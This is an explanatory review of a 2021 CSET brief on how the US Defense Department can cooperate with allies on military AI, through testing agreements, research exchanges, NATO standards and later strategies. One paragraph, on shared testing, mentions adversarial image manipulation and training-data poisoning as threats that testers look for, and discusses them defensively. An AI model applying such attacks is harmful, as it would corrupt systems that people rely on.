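# CSET's "Military AI Cooperation Toolbox": how the United States can work with allies on defense AI

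## What the brief asks and what it finds

*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, an issue brief by Zoe Stanley-Lockman, examines how the US Department of Defense can work with allied and partner countries on artificial intelligence for military use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published it in August 2021. By then the department had dozens of agreements with other countries' militaries, along with research offices abroad, staff exchanges and a place in alliances such as NATO. Stanley-Lockman calls these a toolbox and asks which of them could support cooperation on AI and what each would be good for. She concludes that much of the toolbox could be used for AI immediately, although it serves Europe far better than Asia.

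Stanley-Lockman's background is partly American and partly European. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's undated profile, *Zoe Stanley-Lockman*, lists degrees from Johns Hopkins and Sciences Po in Paris, and work on export controls with the US government during her studies. She then became a defense analyst in Paris and Brussels at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency. EUISS's *Zoe Stanley-Lockman* lists her subjects there as the defense industry, arms exports and military capability development. The Oslo profile lists her next position as a research fellow on military change at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

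### The setting in 2021

The Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in 2018 and launched it publicly in February 2019. In the published summary, the Department of Defense (2018) set out five lines of effort, one of which was to engage companies, universities and international allies. It warned that failing to adopt AI would mean, among other things, "eroding cohesion among allies and partners." A new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was responsible for carrying out the strategy, and its duties included coordinating with other countries.

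Congress had meanwhile chartered an independent group of experts, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in March 2021. In the report's chapter *AI and Warfare*, the commissioners argued that the United States would need allies whose own militaries used AI, and that uneven adoption would threaten the political cohesion of its alliances. The Diplomat's *Is an Alliance of Alliances Around AI Feasible* (2021) examined one of their proposals, to bring allies together around common AI standards and a common operational doctrine. The commissioners also wanted a new body, an Atlantic-Pacific Security Technology Partnership. Stanley-Lockman shares their goal but looks for ways to pursue it without a new body.

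### What AI can do to an alliance

States fight alongside allies because allies share the burden and make an operation look more legitimate. Allies also bring different equipment, rules and national interests, which have always made joint operations awkward. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains how AI could make these problems worse, and both Stanley-Lockman and the commissioners cite it.

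One operational problem is that some members of an alliance will have military AI and others will not, so the "haves" may end up doing most of the work. Lin-Greenberg cites the 1999 air war over Kosovo as a precedent, because many NATO members had few precision-guided munitions and a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. Sharing data is a harder problem. A program that finds missile sites in satellite pictures has to learn from many pictures of known missile sites, and more examples make it more accurate. Governments that share intelligence usually hand over a finished report, which hides how they got the information. But AI needs raw files in bulk, and these can reveal exactly what a country's sensors can and cannot see.

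The other problems concern how allies make decisions. AI speeds up operations, but alliances deliberate slowly. NATO faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when analysts cut their estimate of the Warsaw Pact's preparation time for an attack from 30 days to 14, which left allied governments four days instead of a week to agree on a response. Allies may also trust AI to different degrees. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. The survey measured the general public's trust in AI generally, so it is weak evidence of how a Japanese or Turkish officer would treat a targeting system.

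Interoperability is at risk here, which Stanley-Lockman defines as the ability of forces to operate together because they can understand each other. Following NATO doctrine, she divides it into three parts: technical (hardware and systems), procedural (doctrines and procedures), and human (language, terminology and training).

AI makes the procedural side especially difficult. Stanley-Lockman warns that if countries build decision aids on different legal, doctrinal or policy assumptions, a coalition may field systems that some of its members cannot use. She gives no example, but suppose that two air forces share a data link, and one sends the other a list of targets ranked by an algorithm. If the receiving country's rules require an officer to check the grounds for each target and the algorithm supplies none, the list is unusable even though the link works. Lin-Greenberg gives a related example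 in which the South Korean or German government might refuse to let US forces use AI-enabled weapons on its soil. In surveys, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

Stanley-Lockman's second technical term is TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. These checks establish whether a system works as specified (verification) and suits its intended use (validation). They are difficult for AI, especially deep learning, because a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. The Royal Australian Air Force, for example, tested a search-and-rescue system on an orange life raft in a river and then at sea among whitecaps, to see whether what it had learned in one place carried over to the other. Systems that keep learning after release add a further difficulty, because earlier certification is little evidence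 of how they will behave later. Testing is also a political matter for a coalition, since an ally has little reason to rely on an American system that has passed only American tests in American conditions.

### The argument

From these worries Stanley-Lockman builds a case that runs roughly as follows.

1. The United States has a large network of allies and partners, while China and Russia often act alone. The network is an advantage that its rivals lack.
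2. AI could weaken that advantage. Allies spend less than the Pentagon on digitizing their forces, so the gap in capabilities keeps growing, and forces that cannot work together lose political trust in each other as well.
3. The more ambitious remedies are slow. New agreements take long negotiations, and shared facilities require several governments to commit money.
4. The Pentagon should therefore start with the instruments it already has. Early and modest successes could create good will for harder projects later.

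The claim that allies give the United States an "asymmetric strategic advantage" is official doctrine. Stanley-Lockman credits the phrase to the Pentagon's AI strategy, but it comes from the Department of Defense's *2018 National Defense Strategy Summary* (2018), as her endnote correctly records. The brief gives limited support for its claim that the gap between the United States and its allies is widening. Stanley-Lockman puts other countries' digitization outside her scope and refers the reader to a handful of national documents, so it remains unclear how far behind any given ally was in 2021. Still, the claim was widely shared and is plausible given the difference in spending alone.

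The weakest step in the argument is probably the move from small projects to large ones. Stanley-Lockman words it cautiously, and she expects that sensitivities around data "will likely remain a core obstacle for high-end AI cooperation." An agreement on how to test software does not obviously make a government more willing to share its radar recordings. If good will does not build up as she hopes, the toolbox is still useful, but only for tasks that need little secret data. She also takes political commitment for granted, writing of cooperation with allies that "the will to do so is not in doubt."

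### The toolbox and its table

Stanley-Lockman sorts the instruments into three groups. The first is agreements between governments on defense science and technology, such as those that let countries use each other's test sites. The second is the network of research offices, scientists and exchange officers that the US Army, Navy and Air Force maintain abroad. The third is multilateral bodies: NATO, the Five Eyes partnership of English-speaking allies, and the AI Partnership for Defense, a 16-country forum that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started in 2020.

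Table 1, in the appendix, describes what seven instruments or families of instruments could contribute in each of five areas of cooperation. Each row covers one instrument or family. The row for test and evaluation agreements appears below, with the areas listed vertically.

| Area of cooperation | What test and evaluation agreements could contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and process alignment | Working groups that align software testing policies and processes |
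| Research and development | Technical working groups on new testing methods |
| TEVV | Access to allies' testing infrastructure |
| Personnel | Assignment of employees to foreign test sites |
| Data sharing and standards | Exchange of testing data |

This row is unusually full. For the AI Partnership for Defense, which was less than a year old, Stanley-Lockman enters "too early to assess" under both research and TEVV. For the looser bilateral agreements, she notes that testing is "not explicit." Most of the cells describe possibilities, so a full row shows that an agreement permits five kinds of work, but not whether anyone has used it for AI, what the work would cost or which instrument to try first. The table is most useful as an index. A Pentagon official who wants to send an engineer abroad can look down the personnel column and see which arrangements might allow it.

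### Four findings

Stanley-Lockman first finds that TEVV is very important to military AI cooperation but gets too little attention. Joint trials, exercises and simulations could contribute to shared testing. She also finds that joint research on common priorities can build goodwill for other kinds of cooperation, including agreement on democratic values, though this relies on the same hopeful inference as her main argument. Finally, she finds that links between people and between policies matter as much as compatible machines. In her account, many such links already exist, but the Pentagon underuses them or fails to connect them.

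The remaining finding is that allies and partners in the Indo-Pacific are underrepresented in the main agreements and institutions. Australia and New Zealand have access to the testing arrangements, for instance, but Japan, South Korea and India do not. This gap is awkward for the brief because China, one of the two rivals that motivate it, is in the same region, and existing agreements can't be put to new use where there are none. Stanley-Lockman suggests some partial substitutes and concedes that the region may need more structured tools in the longer term.

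Stanley-Lockman offers findings and options rather than a numbered list of recommendations. She says her pathways are not necessarily "the best or only avenues," but argues that their usefulness is "largely untapped." She gives few direct instructions, one of which is that the Pentagon should assess whether it can apply what it has learned with European allies to the Indo-Pacific.

### Other places to begin

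Lin-Greenberg starts from the same problems but puts more weight on new rules. He would have allies sign formal agreements that spell out who shares what data and which operations may use AI. Existing intelligence agreements might cover some of this, but governments would have to negotiate new ones for the rest. He suggests protecting the most sensitive data with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. To deal with the shortage of time, he looks to the Cold War, when NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures themselves. He admits that this raises the risk of a commander using force in ways the allied governments did not want.

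The toolbox covers some of the problems on his list much better than others. Test agreements and joint research apply directly to the problems of data and incompatible systems. They do very little for ministers who have to agree on a response within hours, a problem Stanley-Lockman discusses only briefly.

In *The Path of Least Resistance*, which CSET published in April 2021, Konaev and Chahal propose starting more specifically with logistics and sustainment. This covers supply, transport, maintenance, and the financial, personnel and health services that keep a force going. They argue that AI is technically easier to adopt here because much of the work happens away from combat, in settings that resemble a commercial business, so militaries can adapt commercial software and mistakes do less harm. It is also easier politically, because about 61 percent of adults in a 2020 survey of 28 countries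 opposed autonomous weapons, and that objection doesn't apply to software that schedules repairs. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were already investing in the area, and British and American army laboratories had worked together since 2016 on partly self-driving supply convoys.

Konaev and Chahal treat logistics as important in its own right. In a war over the Baltic states, NATO would have to move thousands of troops and their heavy equipment across Europe quickly, on railways built to different standards. They propose four ways to start cooperating: common standards for sharing nonsensitive data, joint research, partnerships with private companies, and the use of AI logistics tools in military exercises.

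The two CSET briefs fit together fairly well, since Konaev and Chahal choose a subject for cooperation and Stanley-Lockman looks for the legal and institutional means. Their agreement is not quite independent, however, because Konaev read several drafts of the toolbox brief, for which Stanley-Lockman thanks her.

Lin-Greenberg and several other analysts recommend starting with uncontroversial work, and their usual example is a 2019 agreement between the United States and Singapore on AI for disaster relief. Stanley-Lockman is more skeptical on this point. She observes in an endnote that it is hard in practice to keep software built for disaster relief from being used for surveillance and reconnaissance, and that even the easy cases need close legal and technical work. Logistics may well have the same difficulty, because records of fuel stocks and repair schedules look harmless in peacetime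 but also show how long a force could fight. Konaev and Chahal limit their proposed data standards to nonsensitive datasets, which avoids the problem but probably leaves out some of the data that a coalition at war would most need to share.

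## Agreements for shared testing, research and data

A government that won't share its sensor data may still let an ally's engineers test their software at one of its ranges. The Pentagon has had agreements for this kind of testing since the early 2000s. By 2021 it had separate test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, and another with the rest of the Five Eyes as a group. Stanley-Lockman thinks these agreements are well suited to AI.

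### How a test agreement works

A shared testing agreement sets only general terms. To run a particular test, two governments sign a project arrangement under it that fixes the scope, the duration and what each side will do. The visiting country pays the host the cost of the test each time it uses the range, so neither has to contribute to a common fund. Stanley-Lockman, who takes many of these details from a 2002 agreement with Canada, notes that no other kind of international agreement allows this payment per use. One arrangement can cover several test periods over a number of years, which suits software that changes after its first test.

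Under the same agreements, governments can exchange test results and methods, lend each other equipment, and post military or civilian staff to each other's sites. They can also set up working groups of officials and engineers. Most of the projects have little to do with software. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) publishes a list of projects every year, and the fiscal 2024 edition, *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*, includes a German project to test a new assault rifle in desert, cold and tropical conditions at American ranges.

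Stanley-Lockman proposes that allies buy AI testing from one another in the same way. A test of a learned system is valid only for the conditions in which it was run, so a foreign range is useful because its conditions differ from those at home. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends using test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. American test plans sometimes fall short of this. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives insufficient coverage of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical settings, as a common reason for approving a plan only with conditions.

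The working groups could also address security. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies it. Testers can look for this weakness by running such images through the model. Data poisoning is harder to catch because the attacker corrupts the training data before testing starts. Stanley-Lockman therefore wants allies to document where their data and models came from. She also suggests that they pool test results to learn which attacks and failures are most likely when their forces operate together.

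The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a more ambitious proposal to build joint test beds with allies. Stanley-Lockman concedes that these might be technically better, because their designers could build in the latest methods and combine live trials with simulation from the start. But they would need joint funding. Paying to use existing ranges could fill the gap until joint test beds open, or replace them for countries that cannot afford their own. It would also show early on whether allies are willing to exchange the data that AI testing needs. However, it can't provide a kind of facility that no ally has yet built.

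### A hypothetical test in cold water

Suppose the US Navy has a model that finds ships in drone video, trained mostly on footage from the warm waters around Hawaii. It finds 95 of every 100 ships in new footage from the same waters. The Navy wants to know whether it would work in the Norwegian Sea, so it signs a project arrangement with Norway, pays for two weeks at a Norwegian range and sends three engineers. The Norwegians sail vessels past the drone in fog, in low winter sun and among drifting ice, and record each vessel's true position. The model finds only 70 of every 100 ships in these conditions, and it mistakes some of the ice for boats.

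Norway receives the scores for each condition, but not the model or its training footage. The Americans learn what footage they lack. A working group might then agree that every ship-detection model in a coalition must come with a record of the sea and light conditions in its training data. The Navy retrains the model and returns the next winter under the same arrangement. If the model does well, Norwegian officers have some reason to rely on it in those waters in winter, but much less in the Baltic in summer.

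A real project is similar, though its description does not mention AI. DOT&E reports that the Pentagon is testing ocean sensors and acoustic instruments in three sea trials aboard a Norwegian defense ministry vessel, to take advantage of the distinctive properties of Norwegian waters. The arrangement runs from 2023 to 2027.

### The precedent of Foreign Comparative Testing

Stanley-Lockman cites Foreign Comparative Testing, a program through which the Pentagon tests allies' military products, as evidence that international testing is worthwhile. She reports that 280 of its projects led to procurement over about 40 years. The Department of Defense's *Foreign Comparative Testing (FCT) Program Overview* (2025) gives a newer total of 365, worth more than $12 billion, out of 1,525 technologies assessed. The increase is large for so few years, so the two totals may not cover quite the same things.

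The program finds foreign products that are nearly or fully developed and tests whether they meet an American need. A typical project costs $500,000 to $700,000 a year and lasts 18 to 24 months. Officials deal directly with the company and need no agreement with its government. If the product passes, a military service can buy it within five years without a separate competition. In 2025 the Department of Defense counted 14 active projects in autonomy and 15 in sensors and data analysis, and some of these may well involve AI.

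The program is only a partial precedent for what Stanley-Lockman proposes. It shows that the Pentagon will buy foreign technology once the technology has passed the Pentagon's own tests, but not that an ally would accept an American system based on shared tests, or that the Pentagon would let foreign testers examine its software.

### What holds shared testing back

Few people understand both AI and military testing, and Stanley-Lockman doubts that the working groups could easily find enough of them. The shortage has continued since her brief. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the Pentagon's own testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to deal with emerging technologies such as AI. DOT&E's *T&E Resources* lists AI among the fields in which the Pentagon must recruit, train and keep specialists. An office that is short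 of these specialists at home will be slow to post them to allied countries such as Norway.

Allies may also hesitate to share test data that reveals their systems' weaknesses, though for AI these are the most useful results. In the hypothetical test above, a Norwegian commander would most need to know that the model fails among ice, but that finding would be just as valuable to an enemy. Stanley-Lockman suggests that each country decide beforehand which parts of its testing it is willing to share data from. That would prevent some disputes, but countries could still withhold the most important results. She adds that if shared testing became expensive, European Union members might prefer to spend the money on their own facilities.

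### Reciprocal procurement memoranda

Stanley-Lockman lists 26 countries that have reciprocal procurement memoranda with the Pentagon, more than have test agreements with it. The memoranda are mainly meant to let companies from one country compete for the other's defense contracts, by waiving rules that favor domestic suppliers. She doesn't expect them to help much with joint purchases of AI, because both sides keep exceptions for their own industries and countries such as France may prefer domestic suppliers anyway. She is more interested in their lesser-known provisions, which cover joint research, data exchange, regular meetings and quality assurance.

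The research clauses could support work on methods that let allies build AI together without revealing sensitive data. Suppose three navies each hold sonar recordings they refuse to release. With federated learning, each navy trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and shares only how the training changed the model's numerical settings. A coordinator combines these changes and returns the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The recordings never leave each navy's computers, although the shared changes can still reveal some information about them.

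Homomorphic encryption scrambles data so that another party can do calculations on it without unscrambling it. The result is also scrambled, and only the holder of the key can read it. Synthetic data is artificial data with the same structure as real data. A country could give an ally simulated radar returns that teach a model roughly what a frigate looks like, without revealing how well its own radar detects one. But a simulation leaves out whatever its makers did not know or think to include, and *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* treats synthetic data as a supplement to data from operations.

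Stanley-Lockman acknowledges that these methods were immature and expensive in 2021. She estimates that federated learning needs about ten times as much computing as training on data gathered in one place. Her source is a 2020 podcast, which is weak support for a number that matters to her argument, and no single multiplier is likely to apply in every case. The amount of computing depends on how many rounds of training the model needs, how much the participants' data differ, and what extra protection they add. It would be different for three defense ministries with their own data centers than for a company that trains a model across millions of phones.

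The comparison also doesn't quite fit allies. If the three navies will never put their recordings in one place, their alternative to federated learning is for each to train a model alone on less data. Federated learning might then be worthwhile even if it took ten times the resources, provided the model worked much better. Stanley-Lockman recommends reserving it for narrow, important problems, which seems sound whatever the exact figure. She also recommends joint research on models that need less data and computing.

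**Data exchange annexes.** Two governments can attach an annex to a memorandum that specifies which technical data they may exchange, including classified research. This lets them start with less sensitive material and add more later. Stanley-Lockman uses a US-Israeli annex from 1970 as a model. It covers basic research that could strengthen both countries' technology, "not necessarily in relation to specific operational requirements." It also covers methods of software development, technology forecasting and the testing of new technologies.

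Stanley-Lockman infers that allies could begin by comparing how they write and update software, then turn to sensor data once they trust each other more. The annex is a good precedent for the first step, but the second relies on the same hope about good will as her main argument. She acknowledges that the option to draw up an annex does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

**Meetings of armaments directors.** The memoranda require the senior officials in charge of weapons programs to meet regularly and to consult on new ways of buying equipment. Stanley-Lockman suggests that countries add committees below this level for AI and autonomous systems. This would cost little, but the existing arrangements may be weaker in practice than on paper. *International Agreements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an earlier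 GAO finding that the Pentagon often fails to involve the relevant offices in its reciprocal procurement agreements or to monitor the agreements' progress.

**Quality assurance.** Allies normally use common standards to check that equipment is safe and compatible, but in 2021 there were no settled standards for AI. Many of the memoranda's annexes deal with quality assurance, so Stanley-Lockman proposes using these annexes for interim measures such as benchmarks, audit trails, reporting requirements and reviews at set stages of development. These measures might later become standards.

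The Pentagon has since issued guidance, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). But common practices are still in development even within the department. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* (undated) argues for making AI benchmarks a formal part of Pentagon testing. Experts have also worked on common practices outside government. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of unofficial talks. An annex between two defense ministries could commit their governments, which unofficial experts can't do.

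### Data that governments do not own

Even governments that trust each other may be unable to exchange the data they want. The memoranda let each government share data it owns, but Stanley-Lockman points out that most defense contracts leave the rights with the contractor. For example, an air force might be free to use its drones' records for maintenance and training but still need the manufacturer's permission to give them to an ally. The manufacturer has a reason to refuse if the ally's own drone maker could learn from them.

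The memoranda deal with this only by encouraging governments to seek agreement with their industries so that companies transfer such information on fair and reasonable terms, which leaves the decision with the companies. According to Stanley-Lockman, data rights have also hindered the American military's own use of AI. A government could avoid the problem in future contracts by buying broader rights, presumably at a higher price, but this would not change its rights to data already collected under older contracts.

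### Projects with Singapore, Britain and others

Some of the arrangements in the toolbox are much smaller, such as the 2019 disaster-relief agreement between the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency. Stanley-Lockman sees the project as a possible pilot for work with other partners, partly because the center belonged to the Secretary of Defense's office and could coordinate across the Army, Navy and Air Force.

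The United States and the United Kingdom started a joint academic grant program in 2018, and its first project was on teams of humans and machines. The Pentagon was to contribute up to $3 million and the British defense ministry up to £1.5 million. Such basic research needs little secret data, so Stanley-Lockman thinks many other countries could join similar programs if they were willing to share the cost.

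The Allied Prototyping Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2019, pays for a few prototypes that the United States develops with an ally and hopes to use within five to seven years. By 2021 it had funded work on high-speed propulsion with Norway and on hypersonic vehicles with Australia. Its scope included AI, and Stanley-Lockman thinks it may suit AI better than Foreign Comparative Testing does. But she warns that countries may find it easier to build hardware prototypes together than to run the kinds of trials that AI needs.

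### Use since 2021

The Pentagon was still negotiating a transatlantic testing agreement with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom when the brief came out. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* lists the agreement as in place. Yet none of the projects DOT&E listed for fiscal 2023 through 2025 brings the United States together with those four countries. The projects with several partners all involve members of the Five Eyes. Each of the four countries already had its own test agreement with the United States, so a joint one may have added little.

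For fiscal 2025, DOT&E describes 34 arrangements in effect. Many concern chemical and biological defense, electronic warfare or particular weapons, and DOT&E mentions no test of an AI system in any of its descriptions. The closest are working groups on robotic and autonomous vehicles with Germany and Italy, and an arrangement to lend Germany instruments and software for testing such vehicles. All three began before the brief was published in August 2021, so they can't be a response to it.

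This is fairly good evidence that AI has not become a major use of the test agreements, but it does not rule out smaller uses. The descriptions are short, so a project on electronic warfare or the F-35 fighter could include AI without mentioning it. Data exchange annexes are even harder to trace. According to GAO, the Pentagon typically does not have to report nonbinding annexes or test-facility arrangements to the State Department or Congress.

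Defense One (2024) reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had made a new civilian agreement to jointly test at least one publicly available model. This suggests that a new agreement need not take years when both governments want one. It is weak evidence that defense ministries also need new agreements, because the two institutes were only recently founded.

GAO's August 2026 audit also bears on Stanley-Lockman's claim that the Pentagon could use its existing tools quickly. An umbrella agreement saves time negotiating general terms, but each new project still needs its own paperwork. Review by the Pentagon's top-level offices typically took 3 to 15 months. In January 2025 officials also began a pause of at least six months to check whether certain arrangements matched the new administration's priorities. The number of new and amended acquisition arrangements of all kinds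 fell from 73 in fiscal 2022 to 58 in fiscal 2025, which officials blamed partly on slow reviews and a staff shortage.

Testing seems to have been unaffected by the decline. DOT&E reported 12 new international test documents in fiscal 2023, 16 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, although many of them extended or added to existing projects. Joint research has had more trouble because the Pentagon changed how it divides costs. In its strategy for international science and technology, the Department of Defense (2020) required each country's contributions, in money or in kind, to match the benefits it received. GAO found that, from fiscal 2023, the Pentagon's lawyers advised that project partners had to pay equal shares unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate approved an exception. Some partners could not afford an equal share and withdrew.

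## Exchanges, alliances and shared standards

The Pentagon needs to know which foreign laboratories are worth working with before it can pay for research with an ally, so the US Army, Navy and Air Force each have offices abroad to identify them. The Army and Air Force both have offices in Britain, Japan and Chile. The Office of Naval Research has a global headquarters in London and smaller posts in countries such as Singapore, Brazil and the Czech Republic.

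### What the research offices learn

The staff of these offices visit laboratories, organize workshops, award small grants and introduce foreign researchers to American military scientists. Most of the offices cover a whole region, so they also reach countries that have no formal research or testing agreement with the Pentagon. Stanley-Lockman lists naval grants for work on human-machine teaming in Chile, on systems of several interacting agents in Serbia, and on machine learning methods in Vietnam and Malaysia. She doubts that the United States can lead in every field that AI draws on, and the offices give it a way to follow developments abroad.

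Senior officials seldom hear what the overseas science offices learn. For example, a naval science adviser in Singapore who learns of a good method for training models on small datasets can tell colleagues in the Navy, but has no common database in which to record it and may not know who in the Army or the Air Force is working on the same problem. The overseas offices also have no regular reporting line to the Secretary of Defense's staff, who are best placed to compare findings from around the world. Stanley-Lockman adds that basic research is hard to advertise because its successes are less tangible than a finished product. The staff also can't solve the problem by dealing with foreign ministries themselves, since they are not official representatives of the US government.

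"Military AI Cooperation Toolbox" overstates the lack of records a little when it says that the networks have no databases or directories of their activities. Its list of naval grants comes from a prospectus that the Office of Naval Research published, so at least one service keeps usable records. The problem is that nobody combines such records.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted a small Pentagon unit, the Strategic Intelligence Analysis Cell, to lead the search for new technology across the government. Stanley-Lockman would include the overseas offices in that work. The offices would then have a reporting line, but someone would still have to decide which of many small projects deserve a senior official's attention.

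### Formal and informal exchanges

The services also run exchange programs that send government engineers and scientists to work on specific projects in another country's laboratories. In 2021 these programs covered 16 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so they reach further into Asia than the test agreements. Agreements with India and Taiwan were in preparation. Stanley-Lockman notes that these would make the programs the only instrument in her survey that explicitly allows exchanges of military scientists with those two partners. The programs' rules exclude training and the transfer of technical data, so an engineer can learn how an ally develops software but can't bring home data such as its sonar recordings.

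Other exchanges concern policy. For example, a Dutch officer joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020, and a British liaison officer worked at the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology. The Trilateral Strategic Steering Group is a looser arrangement in which senior American, British and French air force officers have compared ideas since 2013. Its members work in the offices of their air force chiefs and have recently begun discussing AI.

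Members of formal bodies such as NATO have agreed to a procedure and a chain of reporting, so an officer who identifies a problem knows who must deal with it. An informal group can take up a new subject without renegotiating anything, but nobody has to act on its advice. Stanley-Lockman suggests having informal groups propose projects that governments then carry out under their existing agreements. That seems sensible, although the projects would still face months of internal review at the Pentagon.

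The shortage of specialists that holds back shared testing affects exchanges too. Governments would find short assignments easier to accept than postings of several years, but a short assignment gives the visitor less time to learn how the host works.

### How a NATO standard comes into use

An exchange officer can explain one country's methods to another, but an alliance of 32 countries needs a more systematic method. NATO usually uses standardization agreements, in which members agree to implement a common standard. NATO's *Standardization* gives examples ranging from aerial refueling to tests for interchangeable ammunition. Existing agreements also cover image formats, data storage and data links, which AI systems need. These agreements let one ally open another's drone images, but they don't establish whether a model trained on one country's images will work on the other's.

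The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) describes seven phases in the life of a standard. An ally could, for example, propose a standard requiring every image-recognition model used in a coalition to come with a record of the lighting in its training images.

1. The ally submits a proposal that explains the need and its effect on interoperability.
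2. NATO asks the members whether they share the need and have the capacity to work on it. If they do, a committee approves a task.
3. A working group looks for a suitable civilian standard and writes a new one only if necessary.
4. Each government studies the costs and decides whether to ratify.
5. If enough governments ratify and none objects, the Standardization Office publishes the agreement.
6. Governments put the standard into practice and report on their progress.
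7. The working group reviews it at least every five years.

A government has six possible answers in the fourth phase. It can ratify and implement the standard now or later, in either case with or without reservations. It can also decline to ratify or decline to take part. The standard can be published without an answer from every member. Two allies may therefore belong to the same agreement while only one uses the standard, or each uses a different part of it.

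Stanley-Lockman observes that implementing a standard nationally is harder than agreeing on it, and the directive shows why. To adopt the lighting record, a defense ministry might have to change its technical specifications and procurement contracts, then check that suppliers comply. It would also have to teach officers what the record means. For models it had already bought, the contractor might own the information and refuse to release it. *Standardization in NATO*, a Czech government guide, says that countries try to implement standards according to their own timelines and priorities.

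Stanley-Lockman proposes using the reciprocal procurement memoranda to help pairs of countries with this work. For instance, two ministries could agree to use the same contract clause. That would save some effort, but each would still have to pay for its own changes.

### Standards that only militaries need

Civilian bodies also write AI standards, and Stanley-Lockman warns NATO not to duplicate them. She wants the alliance to focus on questions with no civilian equivalent. One is how robust a system must be for a given operation, meaning how well it must keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. A civilian standard might define how to measure errors, but only armed forces can decide how many errors are tolerable when a program sorts satellite pictures or directs air defenses.

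Her other examples include the lighting record and documentation telling a commander whether a decision aid is acceptable in a city, in mountains or near civilians. Such records could prevent obvious mistakes, such as using a model at night when all its training images show daylight, but they wouldn't show how well the model works. A model trained on thousands of foggy images may still miss ships in fog, so allies would also need test results.

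Documentation is a more realistic place to start than minimum levels of robustness, which would be more useful to a commander but probably harder to agree on. Governments would have to decide what risks they accept in each operation, and an enemy could learn from a published threshold what the alliance's systems are expected to withstand.

### NATO's AI strategies

NATO defense ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, two months after the brief came out. The strategy committed NATO and its members to six principles of responsible use.

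| Principle | What it asks of NATO and its members |
| --- | --- |
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable and open to review |
| Reliability | Define each use clearly, and test safety, security and robustness for that use throughout the system's life |
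| Governability | Allow suitable human interaction, detect unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and data |

These principles cover much of what Stanley-Lockman wanted allies to agree on. But they leave a large gap in the area she considers most neglected, because the reliability principle lets a country use NATO's certification procedures, its own or both. Germany and the United States could therefore each certify systems by their own methods, and neither would have to accept the other's results.

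NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into practice. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, the board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's list of milestones, which runs to July 2026, doesn't record the standard's completion. Nearly four years from the board's creation is a long time for a standard meant to be easy for developers to use, though work may well have continued without a public milestone.

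NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it gave top priority to generative AI, which had barely figured in military planning three years earlier. It also gave much more attention to shared testing. NATO now wanted the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The system would use test centers affiliated with NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which supports companies developing technology with military uses.

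NATO planned first to survey existing laboratories, skilled testers and certification services, and then to recommend basic good practices. Test centers would have to determine whether an application was safe and complied with the six principles under various technical and operational conditions. This resembles Stanley-Lockman's proposal to use allies' existing facilities. DIANA had expanded its network to 182 test centers in 28 countries in March 2024. However, the published strategy included no deadline or budget, and a center that helps start-ups develop products may not be equipped to test a secret targeting system.

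The emphasis since then has been on speed. In June 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months, partly by creating NATO standards of approval that several countries could trust. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden also agreed to set up a network of test ranges. The United States was not among the founders. The Latvian range, which specializes in uncrewed systems, began its first TEVV campaign in March 2026. The campaign is the clearest sign so far that NATO is putting shared testing into practice, though NATO does not report what it tested or whether it involved AI.

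European governments have also begun to set up a military AI center, meant to share good practice, anticipate advances in AI and develop practical solutions. In October 2026, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that Britain, Germany and Italy supported France's plan for the center in Rennes, despite early American resistance. The next month, Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partners* (2026) reported that the center was still seeking NATO recognition. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) then named those four countries as France's partners and did not include Britain.

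At the end of November 2026, NATO still listed its 2021 and 2024 strategies as current. But *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defense research center ICDS, argues that the United States has abandoned many of the concerns behind them.

### Trials with allied forces

The Five Eyes countries started joint trials earlier, helped by their long practice of sharing intelligence. Their defense scientists work together in the Technical Cooperation Program, which runs three-year projects on problems all five face. One of these projects, on autonomy, led to Autonomous Warrior, a large trial in Australia in November 2018.

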